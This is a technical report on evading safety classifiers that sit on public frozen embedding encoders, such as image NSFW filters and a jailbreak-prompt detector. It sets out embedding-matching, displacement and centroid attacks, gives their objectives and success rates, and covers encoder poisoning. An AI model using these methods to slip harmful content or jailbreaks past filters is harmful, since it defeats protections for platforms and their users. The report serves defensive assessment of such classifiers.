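# Attacking safety classifiers built on public frozen embedding models

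## How a safety classifier on a frozen embedding model works, and what an attacker may know

A safety classifier separates inputs a service should allow from inputs it should block or send to a human reviewer. Online platforms run these classifiers on uploaded pictures, and chatbot companies run them on users' messages. Many of these classifiers have two parts. The large part is an encoder, a neural network that another organisation trained on a huge collection of text or images and then published. It turns each input into an embedding, a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers. The small part is a head, which the classifier's builder trains to classify inputs from their embeddings. The encoder is called frozen because the builder leaves it unchanged.

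Anyone can download a public encoder, including attackers who want a harmful input to pass the classifier. Builders who rely on a public encoder need to know how much this access helps attackers, and whether a private encoder, several encoders at once, or an encoder trained to resist attack would remove that advantage.

### Encoder, embedding and head

The encoder f maps an input x to an embedding z = f(x), and the head h classifies that embedding, so the whole classifier is h(f(x)). Training changes only h. *Headless Horseman* (Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues, 2020) describes this as minimising a loss L(f(x; φ), y; ω) over the head's weights ω alone, where φ is the encoder's weights and y is the correct label.

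The simplest common head is logistic regression. It computes

p = σ(wᵀz + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Here w holds one weight for each number in the embedding, b is a constant, and σ maps the result into the range from 0 to 1, so p can be read as the probability that the input is harmful. The classifier flags the input when p reaches a threshold, often 0.5. To find w and b, the builder collects labelled examples (y = 1 for harmful, y = 0 for harmless), runs each through the encoder once, and minimises the average of −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p). This average is small when harmful examples get a high p and harmless ones a low p. Since f never changes, the embeddings are fixed and the problem is convex in w and b, so any minimum the search finds is a global minimum. With a threshold of 0.5, the flat boundary wᵀz + b = 0 separates embeddings classified as harmful from those classified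 as safe.

The head is much smaller than the encoder. OpenAI trained CLIP, an encoder that many of the systems below use, on 400 million pairs of images and captions to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) notes that the embedding from CLIP's ViT-L/14 version has 768 numbers. A logistic head therefore has 769 parameters, while the image encoder has roughly 300 million.

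### Why builders leave the encoder alone

A small head needs little training data. *SSAFE* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) built a detector of AI-generated images by training a logistic head on PE-Core, a public image encoder from Meta, with only 10,000 images. It reached 89.4 percent accuracy on the AIGIBench benchmark, compared with 79.4 percent for the best of sixteen earlier detectors, all trained on 288,000 images. Most of that margin comes from the encoder, since the same head trained on the earlier detectors' 288,000 images still scored 88.5 percent. The rest might come from the choice of training images, which included some from newer generators that the earlier detectors had not seen.

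Freezing the encoder also has practical advantages. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* mentions that retraining a large network on a small dataset risks damaging it. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026), which describes a filter for requests to image generators, keeps CLIP's text encoder frozen because retraining it would be expensive and hard to fit into existing systems. A head is also easy to replace when the harmful material changes. One encoder can serve many heads, so a company that already computes embeddings for search can reuse them for safety with almost no extra computation.

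Developers were already reusing models in this way in 2016. In *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2018) examined 16,167 machine-learning projects active on GitHub that year and found that 2,220 of them used at least one of five popular pre-trained networks.

Freezing the embedding model can reduce accuracy. *Detecting AI-Generated Images via Distributional Deviations from Real Images* (2026) argues that frozen CLIP embeddings limit a detector because CLIP wasn't trained to tell generated images from real ones. How much this matters seems to depend on the encoder. Lee and colleagues found that real and generated images are well separated in the embeddings of PE-Core, CLIP and other encoders trained on images with text, but much less separated in those of the DINO family, which was trained on images alone.

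### Classifiers that work this way

NVIDIA's NemoGuard JailbreakDetect is a clear example for text. It looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a language model's safety training. In *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, Galinkin and Sablotny (2024) collected 17,085 prompts, 1,580 of them known jailbreaks, and trained several kinds of head on the outputs of four public text encoders, which they say they did not modify. The best combination overall was a random forest, which takes a vote among many small decision trees, on embeddings from an encoder made by Snowflake. According to NVIDIA, the product takes a 768-number embedding and returns a yes or no with a probability.

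The classifier's accuracy varies widely between datasets, even without an attack. Galinkin and Sablotny found that it missed 4 percent of jailbreaks in a collection shared on Reddit, Discord and similar sites, and wrongly flagged fewer than 1 percent of harmless prompts. On ToxicChat, it missed 81 percent. Measuring an attack's effect therefore requires knowing what the classifier caught before the attack.

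A comparison from Microsoft shows why it is worth checking which encoder a detector uses. In *AttentionDefense*, Siska and Sankaran (2025) trained random forests on three kinds of text embedding. Only one kind fits the design described here, because it came from a small public model in the Sentence Transformers library. Another came from OpenAI's ada-2, which customers can query but not download, and the last came from a word-counting formula. On known jailbreaks, the forest on ada-2 had a higher F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share of jailbreaks caught) than the forest on the public model, 0.85 against 0.76. On new jailbreaks composed by language-model agents, the forest on ada-2 scored lower, 0.67 against 0.74.

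The maintainers of LAION-5B, one of the largest public collections of captioned images, used the LAION NSFW ("not safe for work") detector to filter out 176 million images, about 3 percent of the collection. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the detector as a shallow head on CLIP ViT-L/14, trained on 240,000 examples.

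The filter that came with the image generator Stable Diffusion has no trained head. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out its design from the source code in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*. The filter computes the CLIP embedding z of each finished image and compares it with 17 stored vectors c₁ to c₁₇, each the embedding of a short text that names an unwanted concept. It measures cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, and discards the image if cos(z, cᵢ) exceeds a threshold τᵢ for any i. Three further vectors stand for concepts that need special care. If an image is close to one of them, the filter lowers the thresholds for the other 17. This design still has the form h(f(x)). It is also similar to a logistic head, because the embedding of a class description can serve directly as a weight vector w, as *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language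 Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) explains.

Some detectors score embeddings but do not keep the encoder frozen. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) describes one that judges a prompt by its distance to stored prototypes, using an encoder fine-tuned on harmful and benign examples. An attacker who downloads the original encoder therefore lacks the fine-tuned weights that the detector uses.

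Unusually, the heads in the published examples are public too. NVIDIA's *NemoGuard JailbreakDetect Overview* states that the company ships its random forest and the Snowflake encoder in a single container, and the LAION head and the Stable Diffusion vectors are also publicly available. Private heads arise when companies train their own on their own data. Researchers can rarely inspect such systems, so they use a public head or train one themselves, and withhold it from their simulated attacker.

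### Adversarial examples

This report covers evasion attacks, in which the attacker changes an input so that a classifier already trained and running gives it the wrong verdict. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls the changed input an adversarial example and defines it as an input that resembles the original but changes the model's prediction to what the attacker wants.

To put a number on resemblance, researchers measure the size of the change δ between the original input x and the input the classifier receives, x + δ. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, so ‖δ‖ ≤ ε for some measure of size. For images, researchers usually limit how much any single colour value of any pixel can change. A common budget is 8/255, or eight steps on a scale from 0 to 255, which most people would not notice. Text can't be changed this gradually, because an attacker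 can't add a small number to a word.

The standard way to find a good δ is projected gradient descent. Starting from the original image, often with a little random noise added, the attacker repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₜ)) ].

J is a score that rises as the classifier's answer gets closer to the one the attacker wants. The gradient ∇ₓ J shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase J. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every value moves by the same small step α. The projection Π then brings back within the limits any value that is further than ε from the original or outside the valid range of colours. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) credits the method to Madry and colleagues and calls it the standard benchmark attack for testing defences. Computing the gradient requires the weights, which is why it matters that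 the encoder can be downloaded.

### The safe side of the boundary

Much of the research on adversarial examples counts any mistake as a success, so a cat may be misclassified as a dog or a lorry. Evading a safety head is a targeted attack, because the head must classify a harmful input as safe. With only two classes, any misclassification of a harmful input achieves this, but the direction in which the attack moves the embedding still matters. A large move in an arbitrary direction may take the embedding further into the region that the head classifies as harmful.

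When a detector has a third class, an attack can move an unsafe picture out of the unsafe class without getting it into the safe class. Croce and colleagues tested a detector that gives a picture the class of the most similar image in a labelled pool, with a buffer class for doubtful cases between safe and unsafe. On ordinary CLIP embeddings, it recognised 91.6 percent of unsafe pictures before the attack and 4.2 percent after it. After the attack, 6.8 percent landed in the buffer class, where a human might still look at them, and 89.0 percent landed in the safe class. Croce and colleagues call the change from unsafe to safe the most relevant direction in practice. The opposite error, flagging a harmless picture, is a nuisance to the picture's owner.

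The input must also stay harmful. For pictures, the budget ensures this, since a change too small to see leaves the content as it was. For prompts, the attacker has to preserve the harm while changing the wording. Siska and Sankaran divide a jailbreak into a mechanism, which gets around the safeguards, and a payload, the harmful content or action that follows. A reworded prompt that passes the classifier is useless to the attacker if it no longer carries the payload.

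What an attacker can do also depends on how much of the input they control. Someone who uploads a picture can alter every pixel, but someone who prompts a hosted image generator cannot, because the generator sends its output directly to the filter. Results on pixel perturbations therefore apply to upload filters and dataset cleaning, but only loosely to filters on generated output.

### How researchers count success

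The attack success rate is the share of inputs classified correctly before the attack that are misclassified after it. It excludes inputs that were already misclassified, so the classifier's ordinary mistakes don't inflate the figure. If a head flags 90 of 100 harmful pictures before the attack and still flags 27 of those 90 afterward, the success rate is 63 out of 90, or 70 percent.

AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, is the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful input above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. In *Backbone is All You Need*, Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026) attacked two detectors of AI-generated images with full knowledge of their weights. On the detector built on CLIP, the AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.00, a complete reversal of the ranking, and the attack success rate was 100 percent. On the one built on DINOv2, the same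 attack lowered the AUC from 0.83 to 0.32 and succeeded on 62 percent of images, so even full knowledge does not guarantee success within a given budget and number of steps.

Other studies report accuracy under attack. The LAION detector recognises 99.6 percent of unsafe images when it is not attacked. Croce and colleagues cut this to 28.2 percent, a success rate of about 72 percent, with an attack that used CLIP and no knowledge of the head. When the attacker also knew the head, accuracy on unsafe images fell to zero.

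### Poisoned encoders and attacks on the guarded model

In a poisoning attack, whoever supplies the encoder has planted a flaw in it, whereas an evasion attacker only studies a sound encoder. Ji and colleagues changed a small subset of an encoder's weights so that a system built on it would misread one chosen input. In face recognition, this made the system misidentify a given face as a particular other person 97 percent of the time. In speech recognition, the altered encoder changed accuracy on other inputs by less than 0.2 percent, too little for a builder to notice.

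In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) planted a trigger for a class that the published model did not yet contain. The trigger becomes active when a builder trains their own classifier and adds that class. It survives training because the attacker ties it to internal layers that builders usually freeze. Of the four defences the study tried, only retraining several layers disrupted it. Getting the encoder from a trustworthy publisher protects against poisoning like this but not against evasion.

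Attacking the classifier is different from jailbreaking the language model behind it, which answers the prompt. The classifier has its own weaknesses, and the model may still refuse a prompt that gets past the classifier. To do harm, the same prompt has to get past both.

### Levels of access

NIST classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. White-box attackers know everything, black-box attackers know little or nothing but can submit inputs, and gray-box attackers cover the wide range in between. One of NIST's gray-box examples is an attacker who knows the feature representation and has data similar to the builder's. For classifiers of the form h(f(x)), the gray-box category needs finer distinctions.

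| Level | What the attacker has | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Full white-box | All weights of f and h | Nothing about the model |
| Encoder plus task data | All weights of f, and labelled examples similar to the builder's | The weights of h |
| Encoder only | All weights of f | The weights of h, its training data and its verdicts |
| Queries only | Verdicts or scores for inputs of the attacker's choice | All weights of f and h |
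| Nothing | Other public models, unrelated to the target | Everything about the classifier |

Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) test an attack at the encoder-only level in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*. Abdelkader and colleagues do too, and their attacker does not even know how many classes the head distinguishes. Not knowing this is unrealistic for a safety head, because anyone can guess that the classes are "safe" and "unsafe" and gather examples of both. An attacker who has the encoder can therefore usually reach the level above by training a stand-in for the hidden head.

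Attackers at that level can still differ in what they know. Musso and colleagues vary whether the attacker knows the depth of the head, has 20,000 of the builder's training images or just 200, knows how the builder distorted images during training, and has the builder's dataset or a different one. The attack by Croce and colleagues on the LAION detector falls between two rows, since it used 16 sample images of the target class. Levels can also combine, since somebody who holds the encoder may be able to send queries too.

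The effect of encoder access is the difference in success rate between the encoder-only row and the row that would apply without the encoder, with the budget and the attacker's data held fixed. The row without the encoder is usually "queries only" for a hosted service and "nothing" for a filter whose verdicts the attacker never sees. A high success rate in the encoder-only row therefore does not by itself show that publishing the encoder did damage.

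An experiment by Abdelkader and colleagues shows how much the baseline can matter. Their attack on an image classifier built on a frozen public encoder raised its error rate from 22 percent to 66 percent. Random noise of the same magnitude raised it to 44 percent, so about half of the increase could be achieved without any knowledge of the model.

The notation h(f(x)) also makes plain what an attacker with the encoder still lacks. By the chain rule, the gradient that projected gradient descent needs is a product of two factors,

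∇ₓ J = (∂z/∂x)ᵀ · ∇_z J.

The factor ∂z/∂x describes how each pixel moves the embedding. It depends only on the encoder f, so anyone who has downloaded f can compute it exactly for any input. The factor ∇_z J describes which movement of the embedding would change the verdict, and it depends on h. When h is a logistic head, ∇_z J is a multiple of w, so the attacker is missing only the direction of w. For an encoder like CLIP ViT-L/14, that is one direction in a 768-dimensional space.

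## Why matching an embedding can fool a head nobody has seen

Without access to the head, an attacker doesn't know in which direction to move a harmful input's embedding. In embedding matching, the attacker picks a harmless input t as a target and changes the harmful input until its embedding is close to that of t.

### The argument

The argument has three premises:

1. The head computes its verdict from the embedding f(x) and nothing else.
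2. If a changed input x′ has the same embedding as t, so that f(x′) = f(t), then h(f(x′)) = h(f(t)) for any head h.
3. The attacker can compute f and its gradient for any input.

An attacker who finds such an x′ knows that it will pass if t does. The search doesn't require the head's weights, training data or even type, since a logistic regression and a random forest would each classify x′ the same way as t. In *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) draw this conclusion for every model built on the same embeddings.

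In practice, the attacker uses gradient descent to

minimise ½‖f(x + δ) − f(t)‖² subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The gradient of this quantity is (∂z/∂x)ᵀ (f(x + δ) − f(t)). It has the same form as the gradient for an attack on the whole classifier, but with ∇_z J replaced by the difference between two embeddings, which the attacker can compute.

The method comes from *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2016). For each of 100 random pairs of pictures, the study searched for a change of at most 10/255 that would give the first picture the internal representation of the second. The search didn't use classes, but the network then assigned 95 percent of the altered pictures to the second picture's class and none to the first's. Five other networks assigned between 97 and 100 percent to the second picture's class. These classifications came from each network's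 own final layer, so they don't yet show what happens with a head that somebody else trained later.

The argument applies only to systems that decide from f(x) alone, which excludes a service that also considers the uploader's history or the output of a second encoder. f must also include every step applied to an input before the head receives it, such as resizing or compression. In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) altered images so that their embeddings matched those of unrelated texts. On ImageBind, Meta's public encoder for images, text and sound, JPEG compression before encoding cut the attack's success rate from 100 percent to 5 percent. On AudioCLIP, another public encoder, it cut the rate to 27 percent. But when the attack took account of the compression, its success rates against the protected encoders rose to 88 and 94 percent.

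### How close a match can get

Many different inputs can produce almost any given embedding. Salman and colleagues worked with an encoder that turns a picture of 150,528 colour values into 1,024 numbers, so around any picture there are at least 149,504 independent directions in which a very small change leaves the embedding practically unchanged. But if the attacker can change the harmful picture only slightly, there may be no picture within that limit that has exactly the right embedding, and searches within a limit usually don't find one.

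Sabour and colleagues measured how much of the original distance between the two representations remained after the attack. Near the end of the network, 32 percent remained with a budget of 5/255, 12 percent with 10/255, and 5 percent with 25/255. At the second convolutional layer, much closer to the pixels, 66 percent remained with a budget of 10/255 and 45 percent with 25/255.

Whether a near match fools the head depends on the head's decision boundary. Let m be the distance from f(t) to the nearest embedding that the head would flag, and r the distance between f(x′) and f(t). If r is smaller than m, the head must pass x′. If r is larger, the result depends on the direction from f(t) to f(x′), and the attacker can't check whether the head would flag x′ without access to it. The attacker doesn't know m either, but can choose a target that almost any reasonable head would pass with a wide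 margin.

Another finding by Sabour and colleagues suggests that r is often small enough. The altered picture's embedding was often closer to the target's than any other picture's was. It was also much closer than pictures of the same class usually are to their nearest neighbours. A head that gives the target's whole class the same verdict will therefore probably give the altered picture that verdict too.

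An attack can also succeed when the match is far from exact. With a budget of 1/255, the attack by Zhang and colleagues on ImageBind reached an average cosine similarity of only 0.57 to the target text, but 93 percent of the images received the target label. With 16/255, the similarity was 0.96 and the success rate 100 percent. The weaker match was enough because an ordinary picture and its correct label had an average similarity of 0.29. But this classifier was an easier target than a hidden head with trained weights, because it chose the label whose text embedding was closest to the image's, so the attack aimed directly at the vector the classifier used for the target class.

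Not every network allows close matches. Sabour and colleagues often failed to find any on a network fine-tuned on a narrow set of photographs, even though they had its weights. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) consistently came close to the target embedding by making small changes to the image on ordinary networks, but not on networks trained to resist adversarial examples.

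### An example in 768 dimensions

Since a match is only approximate, its effect on the verdict depends on how far the embedding moves in a direction that changes the head's score. Suppose each embedding is a unit vector of 768 numbers, and the head is linear, with a unit weight vector w and a bias b. The head flags an input when wᵀz + b is at least 0, where z is the input's embedding. A harmful input scores 0.20, so the head flags it.

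A point's distance from a linear classifier's boundary is its score divided by the length of w (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*). Here the distance is 0.20. If the attacker moves the embedding a distance L in some other direction, the score changes by L times the cosine of the angle between that direction and w. To reach the boundary, the embedding must therefore move 0.20 divided by the absolute value of this cosine.

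| What the attacker knows about the head's direction | Size of the cosine | Required movement |
|---|---|---|
| The exact direction | 1 | 0.20 |
| A good estimate | 0.7 | 0.29 |
| One harmless target, 0.20 below the threshold and 1 away | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Nothing (a random direction) | 0.029 on average | About 7 |

With a rough estimate of w, the attacker has to move the embedding only a little farther, 0.29 instead of 0.20. A random direction would not work, because the embedding would typically have to move too far. In d dimensions, the absolute value of the direction's cosine with w averages about √(2/(πd)), or 0.029 for d = 768. At that value the embedding would have to move about 7, but two embeddings of length 1 can be at most 2 apart. Half of all random directions would also raise the score.

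This is an instance of a general result. Fawzi and colleagues prove that to change a linear classifier's verdict, random noise must be larger than the best-aimed change by a factor proportional to √d. They also tested a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten fours from fives in images of length 1. Well-aimed changes altered the verdict at an average size of 0.08, while random noise had to reach 0.97, about twelve times as much, to change the class of 1 percent of noisy copies.

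An attacker who can search for the best direction, but only within a random subspace of m dimensions, falls between these extremes. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) shows that the required change is about √(d/m) times the minimum if the boundary is not too curved. In the example, searching 77 of the 768 dimensions would reduce the movement to about 0.63. The attacker still needs some information about the head to find the best direction in this subspace, for instance from its answers to queries.

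The third row of the table shows what embedding matching achieves. If t scores −0.20 and its embedding is at distance 1 from that of the harmful input, moving all the way to t would lower the score by 0.40, so the embedding crosses the boundary halfway, after moving 0.50. If t scored only −0.05 at the same distance, the embedding would have to move 0.80. A better target is clearly harmless but otherwise similar to the harmful input. If t scored −0.20 but were only 0.6 away, moving 0.30 would be enough, almost as little as with the good estimate of w.

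The attacker can only change pixels, so they need the encoder's weights to find changes that produce these movements among embeddings. Salman and colleagues found that changing a picture in directions chosen by gradient search moved its embedding about 100 times as fast as changing it in random directions. The encoder thus lets an attacker turn a small change in pixels into a large movement of the embedding, but the attacker still needs some knowledge of the task, such as an example of a harmless input, to choose the movement.

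### A test on four recognition tasks

*With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) reported the first large test of embedding matching against classifiers that other people might build on a public network. The researchers trained four such classifiers, for faces, irises, traffic signs and flowers, each starting from a public network. The simulated attacker had the public network's weights but did not know the finished classifier's weights or training data, and sent it no queries before the attack.

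For each task, the study used the training method that gave the best accuracy on ordinary images. For faces and irises, that method froze every layer except the final classification layer, which is the same design as a head on a frozen encoder. For traffic signs, it froze the first 10 of 16 layers and retrained the rest. For flowers, it retrained every layer.

The attack altered an image to minimise the distance between its internal representation at the last frozen layer and that of a target image. Wang and colleagues limited the visible structural difference rather than the change to each pixel, and chose limits at which they could not see the changes. In the targeted test, they drew 1,000 random pairs of images, and an attempt succeeded only if the classifier gave the altered image the class of its target. In the untargeted test, the attacker tried five target images for each of 1,000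 originals and kept the closest match, and any wrong class counted as a success.

| Task | Classes | Layers left frozen | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 65 | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | 1,000 | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | 102 | 0 of 50 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

Both success rates fall as the builder freezes less of the public network. The four tasks also differ in their images, classes and networks, so the table alone can't prove that freezing is the cause. A further experiment by Wang and colleagues makes that explanation much more convincing. They trained another classifier on the same 102 kinds of flower, this time with the public network frozen. With the same budget, the targeted attack succeeded 99.4 percent of the time, up from 1.1 percent. The public network also changed, from ResNet50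 to VGG16, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.

Evading a safety classifier is a targeted attack, so the targeted figures are more relevant here, although forcing an input into one of two classes should be easier than forcing it into one of 65 faces. The study's closest experiment used a two-class classifier, ants and bees, on a frozen network. The targeted attack succeeded 88.0 percent of the time, with a third of the budget that the face attacks used.

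### Matching the wrong layer, and attacking the wrong classes

Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who doesn't know which layers the builder froze. For faces, the success rate stayed above 88 percent when the attack matched layer 13 or a later one, but fell to 1.2 percent at layer 10 and earlier. Early layers represent edges and lines, which a small change to the picture can't disguise. Sabour and colleagues likewise found that much more of the original distance remained at an early layer.

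For traffic signs, the attack worked best at layer 10, the last frozen layer, and less well at earlier or later layers. Beyond layer 10, the attacker was matching representations that the retrained classifier no longer computed. An attacker who faces a head on a frozen encoder should therefore match the output that the head receives. That output is easy to guess if the builder uses the encoder's standard embedding, and harder if the builder uses another layer.

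The table's 100 percent untargeted success rate for the iris classifier is poor evidence for embedding matching. Success stayed close to 100 percent whichever layer the attack matched, and Wang and colleagues explain that the classifier is so sensitive to noise that almost any alteration made it fail. The targeted result is much better evidence, because noise would rarely make the classifier identify the image as one person the attacker chose out of 1,000.

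Wang and colleagues also tried a more obvious attack with the same weights. They used a standard white-box method to make the public network misclassify images among its own classes, then gave those images to the four new classifiers. Fewer than 0.3 percent caused an error. They attribute this to the new final layer, which puts the boundaries between classes in different places, so an image that crosses a boundary in the public network rarely crosses one in the new classifiers.

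The size of the changes probably also contributed. The standard method looks for the smallest change that works on the public network, and these changes had almost no effect on even the noise-sensitive iris classifier. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of direction, but it shows that adversarial examples for a public network can be harmless to a classifier built on it. A test using only such examples could make the classifier look much safer than it is.

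An attacker also has to know which encoder the builder chose, but Wang and colleagues could often identify it with a few queries. They tried several defences, including retraining the classifier to move its representations away from the public encoder's and combining classifiers built on different encoders.

### When the builder has retrained the encoder

Retraining the encoder weakens the assumption that the attacker can compute f. How much this helps the builder depends on how much the retrained encoder differs from the public one.

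Targeted attacks almost always failed on the flower classifier, which was trained for 150 rounds with every layer free to change. When Wang and colleagues retrained all layers of the ant and bee classifier, the targeted attack still succeeded 87.4 percent of the time, compared with 88.0 percent when the network was frozen. They trained it for only 25 rounds, in very small steps, and suggest that its weights hardly changed. A builder could accurately call both classifiers fully fine-tuned, but the retraining protected only the flower classifier.

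*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) reports that its attack through a public image encoder remained effective even after the builder had trained the encoder and head together. The paper's explanation is that a network trained on a large dataset has already converged, so most of the later learning happens in the head.

*SW-ProxyCE* (2026) compares frozen and retrained encoders for EEG, the recording of electrical activity in the brain. At the middle of three attack budgets, classifiers on frozen encoders had an average accuracy of 25.5 percent, with all classes weighted equally, compared with 49.5 percent for fully retrained classifiers. The retrained classifiers also did better at the other two budgets, but their accuracy still fell as the budget grew. Some of the gap may exist because retraining often improves accuracy even without an attack.

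Longer retraining can stop an attack completely. AudioCLIP's developers started with a version of CLIP and trained it further on sound and video. Zhang and colleagues found that images altered to fool a CLIP encoder also fooled an early version of AudioCLIP, which was probably still close to CLIP, but not the final version. An attacker who knows only the name of the original encoder can't tell whether retraining has changed it enough to stop the attack. The builder can find out by using the public weights to run the matching attack against the finished classifier.

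## Ways to attack through the encoder without the head

In embedding matching, the attacker moves a harmful input's embedding toward that of one chosen harmless input. Other attacks through the encoder push the embedding away from its starting point, move it relative to the average embeddings of whole classes, or increase a single number in it. The attacker can also compute a universal perturbation once and add it to many inputs. All these attacks replace the missing factor ∇_z J with something the attacker can compute. They differ in whether the attacker can choose the verdict or can only cause errors.

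### Moving the embedding away from the original

The simplest objective requires only the encoder and the input. Within the budget, the attacker looks for an x′ that will

maximise 1 − cos(f(x′), f(x)).

This quantity is 0 when the two embeddings point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) first subtract the average embedding of a sample of ordinary images from every embedding. They do this because some encoders place all their embeddings to one side of the origin, which makes the angle between two embeddings a poor measure of how much the images differ. The subtraction made the attack slightly stronger on all four encoders they compared.

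Pulfer and colleagues trained a linear head to classify photographs using a frozen DINOv2 encoder, which produces one vector for the whole picture and one for each small patch. They then altered the photographs to displace these vectors, limiting the typical change to about 2.5 steps out of 255 per colour value. Displacing the whole-picture vector cut accuracy from 96.3 percent to 7.9 percent, and displacing the patch vectors cut it to 0.1 percent. An attack that used the head's weights cut it to 0.0 percent, so knowing the head added almost nothing. On CLIP, which can classify a picture by comparing it with the class names, displacement cut accuracy from 55.95 percent to 0.03 percent.

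Displacing the patch vectors with the same altered pictures also lowered the second head's score from 81.4 to 11.6. By contrast, an attack computed for the second head alone left the first head with 40.6 percent accuracy. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports similarly broad damage, including to captioning and depth estimation, from an attack that needs no labels.

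### Why displacement is less reliable with two classes

Almost any large change to an input's embedding will make a classifier with many classes choose a wrong one, but a classifier with only two classes may still label the input harmful.

A simple case shows when displacement works. Suppose the embeddings have length 1 after the average is subtracted, and the head's boundary passes through the origin. A harmful picture with embedding z then has a positive score s = wᵀz. If the attack lowers the cosine to c, and the length stays the same, the new embedding is cz + √(1 − c²)·u, where u is a unit vector perpendicular to z. Its score is

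cs + √(1 − c²)·wᵀu.

At c = −1, the embedding is reversed, so the score is −s and the image passes. At c = 0, the score depends only on wᵀu, which the objective does not control.

Pulfer and colleagues reached an average cosine of −0.8 on a small version of DINOv2. With s = 0.20, as in the earlier example in 768 dimensions, the head would still flag the picture only if wᵀu were greater than 0.27. If u were random, the average size of wᵀu would be only about 0.03, and the picture would nearly always pass. But an attack moves the embedding in the directions in which the encoder is easiest to disturb, and the head may depend on some of these.

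Tests on two-class detectors gave weaker results than this calculation might suggest. Musso and colleagues tried displacement on three detectors of AI-generated images. It succeeded on 50 percent of images for the detector built on CLIP, 51 percent for the one built on Swin, and 28 percent for the one built on DINOv2. With full knowledge of the weights, the rates were 100, 100 and 62 percent. On the CLIP detector, displacement lowered the AUC to 0.54, which means the ranking was close to random, while the attack with full knowledge lowered it to 0.00, which means it completely reversed the ranking.

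Pulfer and colleagues also attacked PaliGemma, a Google model that answers questions about pictures. Displacement reduced its accuracy from 95.9 to 76.0 percent on yes-or-no questions, and from 76.9 to 41.6 percent on questions whose answers were neither numbers nor yes or no. The drop was smaller on yes-or-no questions partly because a guess between two answers is often right, which also limits how much an undirected attack can lower a two-class head's accuracy.

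### Moving between class centres

An attacker who has labelled examples can give the movement a direction. Let μₖ be the average embedding of the examples of class k, and dₖ the distance from f(x′) to μₖ. Abdelkader and colleagues use these distances in place of a head's scores. For an input whose true class is y, their centroid attack will

minimise −log( exp(d_y) / Σₖ exp(dₖ) ).

This loss falls as the embedding moves away from the centre of its own class and toward the centres of the others. With only a harmful class (1) and a safe class (0), the loss for a harmful input is log(1 + exp(d₀ − d₁)). Minimising it moves the embedding toward the safe centre and away from the harmful one, so an attacker can use it to aim for a chosen verdict.

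It also gives the attacker an estimate of the head's direction. If z is the altered input's embedding, the difference d₁² − d₀² equals 2(μ₀ − μ₁)ᵀz plus a constant, so increasing it moves the embedding in the direction from the harmful centre to the safe centre. The weight vector of a logistic head trained on similar examples often points roughly the opposite way, from safe to harmful. As the earlier example showed, a rough estimate of this direction can be almost as useful as the exact one.

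Abdelkader and colleagues tested the centroid attack on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, it reduced the target classifier's accuracy to 10.57 percent, while projected gradient descent on a surrogate network's outputs reduced it to 11.01 percent. At 4/255, the centroid attack was the weaker of the two, leaving accuracy at 37.64 percent compared with 35.24 percent.

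This experiment suggests that an attacker who has the class centres gains little from a head's outputs. It doesn't measure the effect of sharing an encoder, because the surrogate and the target were separately trained networks of the same design.

### Class centres made from words

Since CLIP embeds text as well as pictures, an attacker can also describe the classes in words. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Anti-forensics Attack against Image Forgery Detection via Multi-modal Guidance*, used this method against detectors of fake images built on CLIP or its variants. With R as the embeddings of phrases about genuine photographs, and F as those of phrases about forgeries, their attack will

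minimise Σ_{a∈R} (1 − cos(f(x′), a)) + Σ_{b∈F} cos(f(x′), b).

The table compares detailed descriptions, generic class names, and plain displacement, which used no text. It shows the percentage of fakes that each of four detectors caught with a budget of 8/255.

| Detector | No attack | Displacement | Generic class names | Detailed descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIDA | 93.7 | 62.6 | 25.0 | 10.0 |
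| LEGION | 74.7 | 34.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| FakeVLM | 99.3 | 80.7 | 54.9 | 37.6 |
| Effort | 90.8 | 91.4 | 12.9 | 9.4 |

Displacement, which moves images away from the original, tended to make them look more fake to Effort. The detector caught a slightly larger share of fakes, but its accuracy on genuine photographs fell from 67.2 to 41.1 percent. The attack with detailed descriptions made both fakes and genuine photographs look genuine to Effort, raising its accuracy on genuine photographs to 95.5 percent.

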